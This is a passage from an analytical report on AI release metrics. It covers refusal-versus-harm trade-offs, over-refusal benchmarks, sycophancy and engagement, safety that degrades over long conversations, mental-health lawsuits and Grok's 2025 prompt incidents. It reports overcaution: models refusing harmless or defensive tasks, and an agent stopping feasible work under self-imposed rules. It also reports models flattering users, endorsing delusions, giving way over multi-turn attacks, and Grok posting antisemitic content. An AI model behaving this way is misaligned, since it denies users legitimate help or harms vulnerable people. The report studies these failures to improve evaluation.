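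Twenty refusals would be acceptable to withhold instructions for a weapon but excessive to prevent a crude joke. The number of refusals per harmful answer prevented also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of requests were harmful, the same change of setting would cause about 2 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If 0.01% were harmful, it would cause about 200.

This is a reason to use different settings for different groups of users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes releasing one model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. If the vetting works, few Mythos users have bad intentions, so applying Fable's safeguards to them would mostly obstruct legitimate researchers.

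A better model or filter can reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, which moves the whole trade-off curve. A drop in harmful answers doesn't show whether this has happened, because the new version may only be stricter. To find out, engineers can adjust the new version until it refuses as many harmless requests as the old one, and then compare how many harmful answers each gives.

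### Tests for over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Three of the researchers labeled the replies by hand. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused 21.6% when it used its original system prompt. Without it, the model fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Meta removed the system prompt after this and other criticism.

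A Mistral model refused almost no harmless prompts, but also complied with the most harmful ones. Adding a safety prompt improved its responses to harmful requests, but it then fully or partly refused 18.8% of the harmless ones. Editing the system prompt can therefore change the balance between safety and over-refusal without changing the model's weights.

The test soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically built a larger one, *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless requests that still looked suspicious, then kept those that at least two of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused.

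Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, but later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also became less safe, so part of that improvement came from refusing less overall.

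Like OpenAI's hard test sets, the 1,000 hard prompts are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often models refuse in ordinary traffic. Cui and colleagues also estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts labeled harmless are harmful, so a model that refuses 1% of them might be refusing only harmful ones.

Counting refusals is difficult too. The simplest method searches replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Cui and colleagues found that it came within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's judgment on the two models they checked, but *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that it found only 46 of 80 refusals because the rest contained no standard phrase. Those replies came from a model after experimenters had altered its internal activity, sometimes until it produced gibberish, so the search probably does better on normal text. Still, a company that relied on it could train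 a model to refuse more politely and record this as a fall in refusals.

An AI agent can also fail to help by stopping early, and a refusal count would miss most of these cases. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Edwin Arbus, a company spokesman, said that during long tasks Claude sometimes follows its own rules so strictly that it declines available actions.

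Averages can also hide a field in which a model is almost unusable. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested biology research prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts at the harmless ones. Those attempts covered only 12 prompts, tried five times each, so they can't give a precise refusal rate for biology, but a biologist would have noticed the problem quickly. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost none of the prompts in the standard wording.

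Refusing is not always the safer error, because a model that refuses to check a sequence for danger may let a dangerous one through. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to examine 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 that stood in for toxins. Opus 4.8 declined 18 of the harmless sequences and 71 of the toxin stand-ins. A company that sells a model for defensive work should count refusals as failures whether the sequence is harmless or dangerous.

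### Reducing both errors

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method meant to avoid the choice between complying and refusing. Earlier models learned to judge the user's intent, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting fireworks material from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

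The new method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. One grader scores its safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A clear violation scores 0 for safety and gets no reward, however useful it is. A refusal that explains the problem and offers a safe alternative can still get a good reward because it helps the user indirectly.

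Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 87% of the first model's replies safe and 90% of the second's. They found the second model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first's in 30%. GPT-5 also beat o3 on both safety and helpfulness, though the two differ in many other ways. On dangerous biology questions, reviewing software rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. All this evidence comes from OpenAI, but it suggests that training can improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

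The formula still allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness. Suppose a mildly unsafe answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, for a reward of 0.63. A fully safe alternative that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.60, so training favors the mild violation. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness strictly within the safety policy, but the reward enforces this only for clear violations. The company would need a separate release gate to limit mild ones.

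Anthropic has put more emphasis on classifiers, separate models that screen conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers made the system much harder to manipulate without refusing much ordinary traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of protection, so a company can improve the tradeoff between safety and over-refusal by using more computing power.

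How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the flagged request. When the safeguards on Fable 5.1 flag a cybersecurity request, most versions of the product pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The software blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, although the two have identical weights. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

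Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately with Fable 5.1. Its September 2026 safety report says it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, while it worked to reduce false alarms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the next version, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. If so, the trade-off between safety and over-refusal has improved. But the 55% includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it doesn't show how many of the newly allowed requests are harmless.

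### What the 2026 safety reports show

Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 includes both error rates for several models. Anthropic tested harmful and harmless prompts on 16 sensitive topics in seven languages, first through the API, which developers use without Anthropic's system prompt, and then on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful reply and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

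| Model | Harmful replies, API | Needless refusals, API | Harmful replies, claude.ai | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.55% |

Every model gave fewer harmful replies and refused more on claude.ai, and Anthropic credits the safety instructions in its system prompt with the stronger handling of harmful requests. Over 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, Opus 5 would give 220 fewer harmful replies there and 38 more needless refusals. But if only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the same rates would mean about 170 extra refusals for each harmful reply prevented. The true number is probably lower, because most ordinary requests are less sensitive than the test prompts and less likely to trigger a refusal.

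Successive releases have moved in opposite directions on refusals. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks most often of the models compared, and refused malicious ones least often. A company that published only one of the two refusal rates could present either release as an improvement.

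Even a pair of rates can miss the quality of the replies. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health metrics for that model track only policy violations, not whether the reply helped the person. A chatbot could do well on such a metric by giving everyone in distress the same cautious paragraph.

### What engagement measures

Companies measure engagement in several ways. A thumbs-up shows a user liked a reply enough to click. A side-by-side comparison shows which of two replies someone prefers after reading both. Return visits show whether the person came back the next day or week, which could be out of satisfaction or habit. These measures are good evidence of a reply's quality when users can check the result, for example by running the code the chatbot wrote. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner usually can't check the answer that way, and may reward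 the reply that agrees with them.

Experiments show this preference. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated themselves 13% more likely to use a model again for similar questions after a sycophantic reply, both in a hypothetical scenario and in a live chat. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

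The choice of metric can change the result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants were less satisfied with an objective chatbot than with an ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less, but they exchanged about as many messages with it (3.57 per discussion against 3.38). Someone judging by ratings would have dropped the objective version, even though conversation length gave no reason to prefer either. The ordinary chatbot scored about as well as the deliberately flattering ones, so an honest model can score lower than an existing product even if nobody designed that product to flatter.

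Researchers who ran experiments on sycophancy in 2025 worry that companies have an incentive to build flattering models because users prefer them. OpenAI has promised to block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good. That promise addresses the incentive only if the company decides in advance how much an engagement gain may offset a behavioral problem.

Training a model to flatter less can also go too far. Anthropic's June report on Sonnet 5 says sycophancy had fallen markedly, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" replies, meaning needlessly discouraging ones. A limit on sycophancy therefore needs to be paired with a limit on such replies, just as a limit on harm needs to be paired with one on refusals.

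### Three rules for combining the measures

Suppose a company must choose among four candidates to replace its current model. The numbers are invented. The last column is a weighted score, equal to the return rate minus twice the rate of harmful replies minus the rate of needless refusals, all in percentage points.

| Version | Harmful replies | Needless refusals | Users who return next day | Weighted score |
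|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.0% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 55.5 |
| A | 2.6% | 0.5% | 62.0% | 56.3 |
| B | 1.8% | 0.8% | 60.0% | 55.6 |
| C | 1.9% | 0.5% | 60.2% | 55.9 |
| D | 1.7% | 0.4% | 59.5% | 55.7 |

A scores highest on a weighted sum, even though it gives harmful replies 30% more often than the current model. The extra 0.6 points of harm lower its score by 1.2 points, but the 2-point rise in return visits outweighs that. The company could block A by raising the weight on harm above about 3.3, but a larger rise in return visits could still offset the same increase in harm. At a weight of 5, a rise of more than 3 points would be enough.

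A weighted sum does make sense for comparing harmful answers with needless refusals, since any filter setting implies relative weights for the two. By Anthropic's figures, Opus 5 on the API gave harmful replies to 1.12 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than Opus 4.8 and refused 0.26 points fewer of the harmless ones. Opus 5 is better only if a point of needless refusals matters at least 4.3 times as much as a point of harmful replies. That ratio might be reasonable, since there are many more harmless requests than harmful ones, but the company should choose it before it sees which model benefits.

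With separate limits, higher engagement cannot make up for more harm. Suppose the company requires at most 2.0% harmful replies, at most 0.6% needless refusals and at least 60% of users returning. A fails on harm and B on refusals. D is the safest candidate and refuses least, but it fails because slightly too few users return. Only C passes. A more honest model may well have results like D's, so a strict floor on engagement can block the releases that a behavioral policy is meant to encourage.

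Separate limits also block good releases by chance. Suppose each test requires evidence that the model is within a limit, and an acceptable model has an 80% chance of passing each one. It then has only a 33% chance of passing five independent tests (0.8⁵). Restoring an overall 80% chance requires about a 96% chance on each test, which takes roughly 1.8 times as many graded replies. However, adding limits doesn't make a bad release easier to approve. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that exceeds its limit, a model that exceeds any limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

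Some sets of limits are impossible to meet. On the trade-off curve in the first example, no setting meets limits of both 200 harmful answers per million requests and 0.6% needless refusals. A company that set those limits would have to improve the model or revise a limit. Requiring each model to be no worse than the last on every measure causes a similar problem. On the API figures, that rule would have blocked Opus 5 despite its lower refusal rate.

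Another rule sets limits on harm and refusals and uses engagement only to choose among the versions that pass. C and D both pass, and this rule would pick C because it gets more return visits, even though D does better on harm and refusals. The company should therefore use engagement to choose only when the candidates' differences in harm and refusals are too small to distinguish from noise.

This version is the best of the three for a release gate, but it is weaker when a company tests many candidates. If 20 versions pass and the company releases the one with the most return visits, it also selects for any fault that raises return visits and isn't covered by a limit, as OpenAI did with flattery in April 2025. Sycophancy therefore needs its own limit before engagement can safely break ties. Whether users achieved what they came for is a better tie-breaker, when the company can measure it.

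A company might object that people who abandon a chatbot gain nothing from its safety and may move to a rival with looser limits. That justifies setting a low floor on engagement, such as 55% in this example, to catch a product failure. D would easily clear that floor.

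## What harms does a per-response error rate miss?

The limits considered so far are all shares of replies, so they can miss trajectory-level harm, which develops over one or more conversations rather than in any single reply. For example, a user may tell a chatbot every evening that he suspects his neighbors are watching him, and the chatbot may agree a little more readily each time. A reviewer who graded the replies one by one might pass them all.

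### From replies to conversations and people

A low error rate per reply can mean a high rate per conversation. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being bad, a conversation of 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad reply (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The chance is 2% for 20 replies and 63% for 1,000.

This calculation treats replies as independent, which they aren't. A model reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one, so one bad reply can make another more likely. Suppose that after the first bad reply, the chance of another rises from 0.1% to 20% for the rest of the conversation. A 200-reply conversation still has an 18% chance of containing a bad reply, but those that do will average about 22. The error rate across all replies is then about 2%, 20 times what the company would find if it tested only first replies.

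The error rate also doesn't show who gets the bad replies. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users, every user receives 1,000 replies a month, and 1,000 of each chatbot's million replies are bad. Both have an error rate of 0.1%, but the first gives every user one bad reply, while the second gives 500 each to two users.

| Indicator | One bad reply each | 500 bad replies to each of two users |
|---|---|---|
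| Bad replies as a share of all replies | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Users with at least one bad reply | 100% | 0.2% |
| Users with at least ten bad replies | 0% | 0.2% |

If the company counted users with at least one bad reply, the second chatbot would look 500 times better, even though half of its replies to two of them were bad. One flattering reply a month probably does little damage, but 500 could do a lot.

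Even a low error rate can give a heavy user several bad replies a month. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, are suing OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, their complaint puts her ChatGPT activity at 10,761 messages in September 2025, or about 360 a day. If each message got a reply, an error rate of 0.1% would have given her about 11 bad replies that month.

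### Do replies get worse as a conversation goes on?

The clearest evidence against independence between replies comes from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026). Three open models each received two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies. If replies were independent, the share would have stayed about the same.

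Growing pressure from the simulated user may not be why the model's replies kept getting worse, because the classifier rated more of that user's messages safe as the conversations went on. Salmani and Lewis suspect that a model's earlier concessions, which remain in the conversation, make later ones more likely. They caution that an innocent-looking follow-up can still serve a harmful aim, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. It also can't show how ordinary conversations develop, because few people press the same forbidden request 50 times.

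Splitting a request into steps has a similar effect. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces HarmAmp, a benchmark in which a simulated user either asks for a harmful result outright or works toward it in about four planned steps. On 132 malicious goals, GPT-5-mini's harm score was 0% when the user asked outright and 14.4%, or 19 of the goals, over several turns. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.8% to 42.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 9.9% to 86.4%.

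A release gate that tested only single prompts would therefore have given GPT-5-mini a perfect result. But the benchmark simulates wrongdoers who follow a plan, so it measures how much a model helps people harm others and can't show what happens to a well-meaning user whose own thinking goes wrong.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) studied that problem with real conversations. They collected transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm after using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. From these they chose 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, in which the chatbot had done things such as endorse a delusion or declare romantic feelings for the user. They replayed each excerpt to other models, which answered each of the user's messages in turn, and used an LLM judge to score the answers.

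The judge found delusional behavior in 86.2% of the original replies, compared with 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o did much better the second time partly because the researchers had picked moments when the chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both showed delusional behavior in about 50% of replies, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

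Moore and colleagues then lengthened the history by adding earlier messages from the same conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and the rate of behavior that presented the chatbot as a friend or partner by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

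These rates can't be applied to ordinary users, because all 18 people had reported harm and the researchers selected the worst parts of their transcripts. The replay also gives the new model a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray. A better model might have kept the conversation from reaching that point, and the user can't respond to a better answer in a replay.

### When the same average hides a different conversation

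Two models can behave well equally often but at different times. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through ChatGPT's chat interface and half through the API. A third model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or delusions. Two research assistants graded every reply for four bad behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four good ones, such as referring the user to outside help.

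In the chat interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to help about equally often. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation continued. A company that counted only referrals per reply would have seen little difference, though GPT-5's pattern is probably safer for someone whose condition is getting worse.

Grading replies one at a time also didn't show whether the conversation made sense. One simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital, apparently while still typing to GPT-5, which responded positively throughout.

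GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat interface. Researchers usually test through the API because it is cheaper, but a company should run its long-conversation tests on the product people actually use.

In mid-August 2025, soon after GPT-5's launch, the audit's prompts were run on it through the API and drew about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues ran the same prompts through the API under the same model name and found roughly the reverse. GPT-4o's results barely changed in that time. OpenAI was updating GPT-5 in this period, and its published tests include a version called gpt-5-oct-3, so an update may well explain the reversal.

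When products change this fast, a company can't rely on one measurement at launch, and an outside auditor's finding may be out of date within weeks. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the attention paid to safety benchmarks is therefore "practically for naught". That goes too far, since they noticed the change by repeating the benchmark.

The audit can't show how often ordinary users encounter this behavior. A model wrote the user's side, the prompts all concerned troubled or fringe thinking, and 20 turns is far fewer than many people take in one sitting. The conversations ran in a temporary mode, so they didn't test the effect of ChatGPT's memory. The two assistants agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviors.

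### Counting people instead of messages

OpenAI is one of the few organizations that can measure ordinary use. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users and the share of messages that show certain signs of distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
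| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figures aren't fully comparable because the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message figure includes implicit ones. The categories also overlap.

A rate of one message in 10,000 can still involve many people. Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million that month, and 0.07% of them is 560,000 people. These figures describe the users' state, not the quality of the replies, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

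They do show how easily an overall error budget can hide failures that affect a small group, as in the earlier example of a little-used language. Under a 99.9% objective, bad replies to every message with signs of psychosis or mania would use up only a tenth of the budget, so these users need their own objective.

If 0.07% of users send 0.01% of messages, the average flagged user sends about one-seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. If the average user sent 21 messages a week, each flagged user would average about three flagged messages a week. The average doesn't show whether most of these people sent one flagged message or a few of them sent hundreds.

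OpenAI warns that the estimates could change significantly because events this rare are hard to measure. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in such conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

### What OpenAI has acknowledged and changed

After the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows (*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

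In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower in August 2026 on a different test that also used long conversations about self-harm, which suggests that the problem can return with a new release.

In May 2026 OpenAI began to address risk that builds up across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It can then respond more carefully to a request that looks ordinary by itself if the same person showed signs of suicidal intent in an earlier conversation.

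OpenAI tested these updates on conversations designed to be difficult. In long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't report the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves 70% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. The summaries also cover only self-harm and harm to others, not delusions or growing emotional dependence.

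Courts are now considering some of these harms. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a California court had combined several cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits on 14 October.

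Several of the complaints concern whole conversations more than single replies. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two in which plaintiffs allege that months of conversations brought on psychosis. A third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical discussions with ChatGPT. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), his father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A reviewer who saw only one of these replies about Greek philosophy would probably find nothing wrong with it.

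These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes those in the Raine case. The company argued that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

### Indicators for conversations and users

The simplest alternative is to count bad conversations instead of bad replies. A company could define a bad conversation as one with at least three bad replies, or one in which the chatbot endorses a delusion and never corrects itself, and set an objective for the share of conversations that are not bad. Longer conversations have more chances to go wrong, so the company should compare conversations of similar length. It should also track whether a release makes conversations longer, since that exposes people to more risk even if the replies are no worse.

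A count per conversation misses someone who starts a new chat every hour. Counting by user-week, meaning one person's use over one week, catches this pattern. The company could track the share of users who receive ten or more flattering replies in a week, which would have distinguished the two imaginary chatbots. User-weeks also fit the statistical tests described earlier better than single replies do, because different users' weeks are much closer to independent. By the sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.105% of users takes about 112,000 users per group, which ChatGPT easily has but most companies don't.

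A running risk score can detect a slow build-up of risk during a conversation. Suppose a judge grades the risk of each reply from 0 to 1, and the company blocks any reply above 0.8. After each reply, the company multiplies the conversation's score by 0.9 and adds the new grade. If replies in an ordinary conversation average 0.05, the score levels off near 0.5. If every reply scores 0.3, the score passes 2 at the eleventh reply, although no reply comes close to 0.8. The company could set an alarm at 2 and count the conversations that reach it.

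*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) combines three signals into a more elaborate score: how far the conversation has moved from the user's first request, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. Accuracy here is the chance that a harmful conversation scores higher than a harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. A weighted sum of the signals got only about 0.60 on the paper's artificial test conversations. A small model trained on such conversations reached 0.92 on attacks written by people, while Qwen3Guard, an existing classifier, reached 0.997.

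Their work also shows that tests of such scores can easily mislead. In one older data set, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had a single message, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly. All their harmful examples involve people trying to extract something forbidden. Nobody has shown that the same signals would detect a chatbot gradually confirming a user's delusion, where the topic may never change and the model may have nothing to refuse.

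A score is more useful if the system can respond during the conversation. Guo and colleagues trained a monitor that reads the conversation and can ask about the user's purpose, steer the answer, suggest a different goal or refuse. Training penalized it for intervening in harmless conversations and for intervening more than twice in malicious ones. They report that it reduced harm substantially with few needless refusals.

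The last approach is to follow heavy users. Each month a company could take a random sample from the 1% of people who send the most messages and have reviewers read their conversations in order. Reviewers could record how long it took before the first unsafe reply and whether the model recovered afterward, which Salmani and Lewis also recommend measuring. Many heavy users will be programmers, so the company would need to sample personal conversations separately.

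### What these indicators cost

The first drawback is delay, since a count per user-week takes a week and the two psychosis complaints describe harm that developed over several months. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, an indicator that needs three months would measure a version users no longer had. These indicators can't stop a bad release in its first days, so companies also need to test long simulated or replayed conversations before launch. They can then use the slower counts to check whether those tests predicted what happened to real users.

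The second is privacy. To count bad replies per person, the company must link that person's conversations, and a running score for signs of psychosis is in effect a medical record. Moore and colleagues had eight people remove identifying details from the short excerpts by hand, but judged that they couldn't do this reliably for the longer histories, so they kept those private. A company can reduce the intrusion by storing a count instead of the text and deleting the count after a fixed time, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. It would still wrongly flag many people, because signs of psychosis are so rare that most flags would be false.

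Third, harm is hard to attribute to any one release. People in distress may use a chatbot more because they are in distress, so heavy use and harm can go together even if the chatbot did nothing wrong. Bowen Wan, for example, was losing her job at the time and feared that her medicine was hurting her in interviews. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision and only later devised a plan for her to stop taking the medicine, so the trouble may not have started with the worst reply.

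If the company keeps a random group of users on the old version, as suggested earlier, other causes of distress should affect both groups equally. The count can still rise because a warmer model encourages more people to talk about problems they already had, so the company would also have to grade the replies to those people.

Long conversations can also span several model versions. Someone who has used the same chat since spring may have received replies from three models, and the current one reads what the others wrote. If earlier concessions make later ones more likely, as the experiments suggest, a rollback won't fully undo the damage, because the restored model will continue a conversation that still contains the faulty version's replies. The company could offer these users a fresh conversation, or have the restored model read only a corrected summary of the old one.

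## What went wrong with Grok's prompt changes in 2025?

In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to undo changes to the system prompt, or instructions, of its chatbot Grok three times. Each time, it blamed the instructions and not the underlying model. Restoring an old system prompt should be the easiest kind of rollback, because the company only has to put back the earlier text.

Much of what Grok writes is public. Users of X, the social network that Musk also owns, tag @grok in posts, often to ask whether a claim is true, and the bot replies publicly.

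### February: an instruction to ignore critics

Within days of Grok 3's release in February, users who asked it who spread the most misinformation on X found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out.

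The line was probably live for only a day or two. According to *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), from the AI news site The Decoder, Grok 3 was still calling Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation on 22 February, and Babuschkin confirmed the reversal on the 23rd. The site also relays a claim that reviewers had missed the change before a larger update went live, which is hard to reconcile with Babuschkin's account. xAI needed a review if the employee made the change without asking anyone, or a better review or a test if reviewers looked and missed the line.

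By mid-April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump anyway, even when The Decoder's reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have trained the model further or otherwise adjusted its output. Anyone monitoring only the prompt would have concluded that xAI had fully reversed the February change.

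### May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited Grok's prompt so that it gave a set response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so when users asked about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI said the edit had circumvented its review process but did not say what happened to the person who made it.

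Users again noticed first and shared screenshots the same day, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that the replies went on for "a few hours". Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports only that they seemed to have stopped by Thursday. xAI restored the previous prompt.

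On Thursday, Grok also told a user that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the unauthorized edit, which reportedly told Grok to doubt mainstream accounts. But the prompt that xAI published on 16 May, after the restoration, also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to the Wall Street Journal report *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025). By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on the Holocaust, so that line alone can't have caused the fault.

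xAI announced three reforms, which IT-Online lists. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". And a monitoring team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

### July: sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

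The July episode began less than eight weeks later. According to xAI's statement, reproduced on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, late on 7 July the company updated code that prepares what the model reads. The update added retired instructions to the prompt.

The next day, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and told users how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer. Members of both houses of Congress wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that the bot had repeated one antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour. The timeline below combines xAI's statement with press reports and the prompt history on GitHub.

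| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | Musk calls one of Grok's answers a "major fail" and says he is working on it |
| 6 July | xAI publishes a new prompt that permits "politically incorrect" claims |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | xAI updates the upstream code |
| 8 July, 7:53 AM | *Fortune* reports complaints that Grok has shifted to the right |
| 8 July, morning | xAI staff notice the bad replies and start to investigate |
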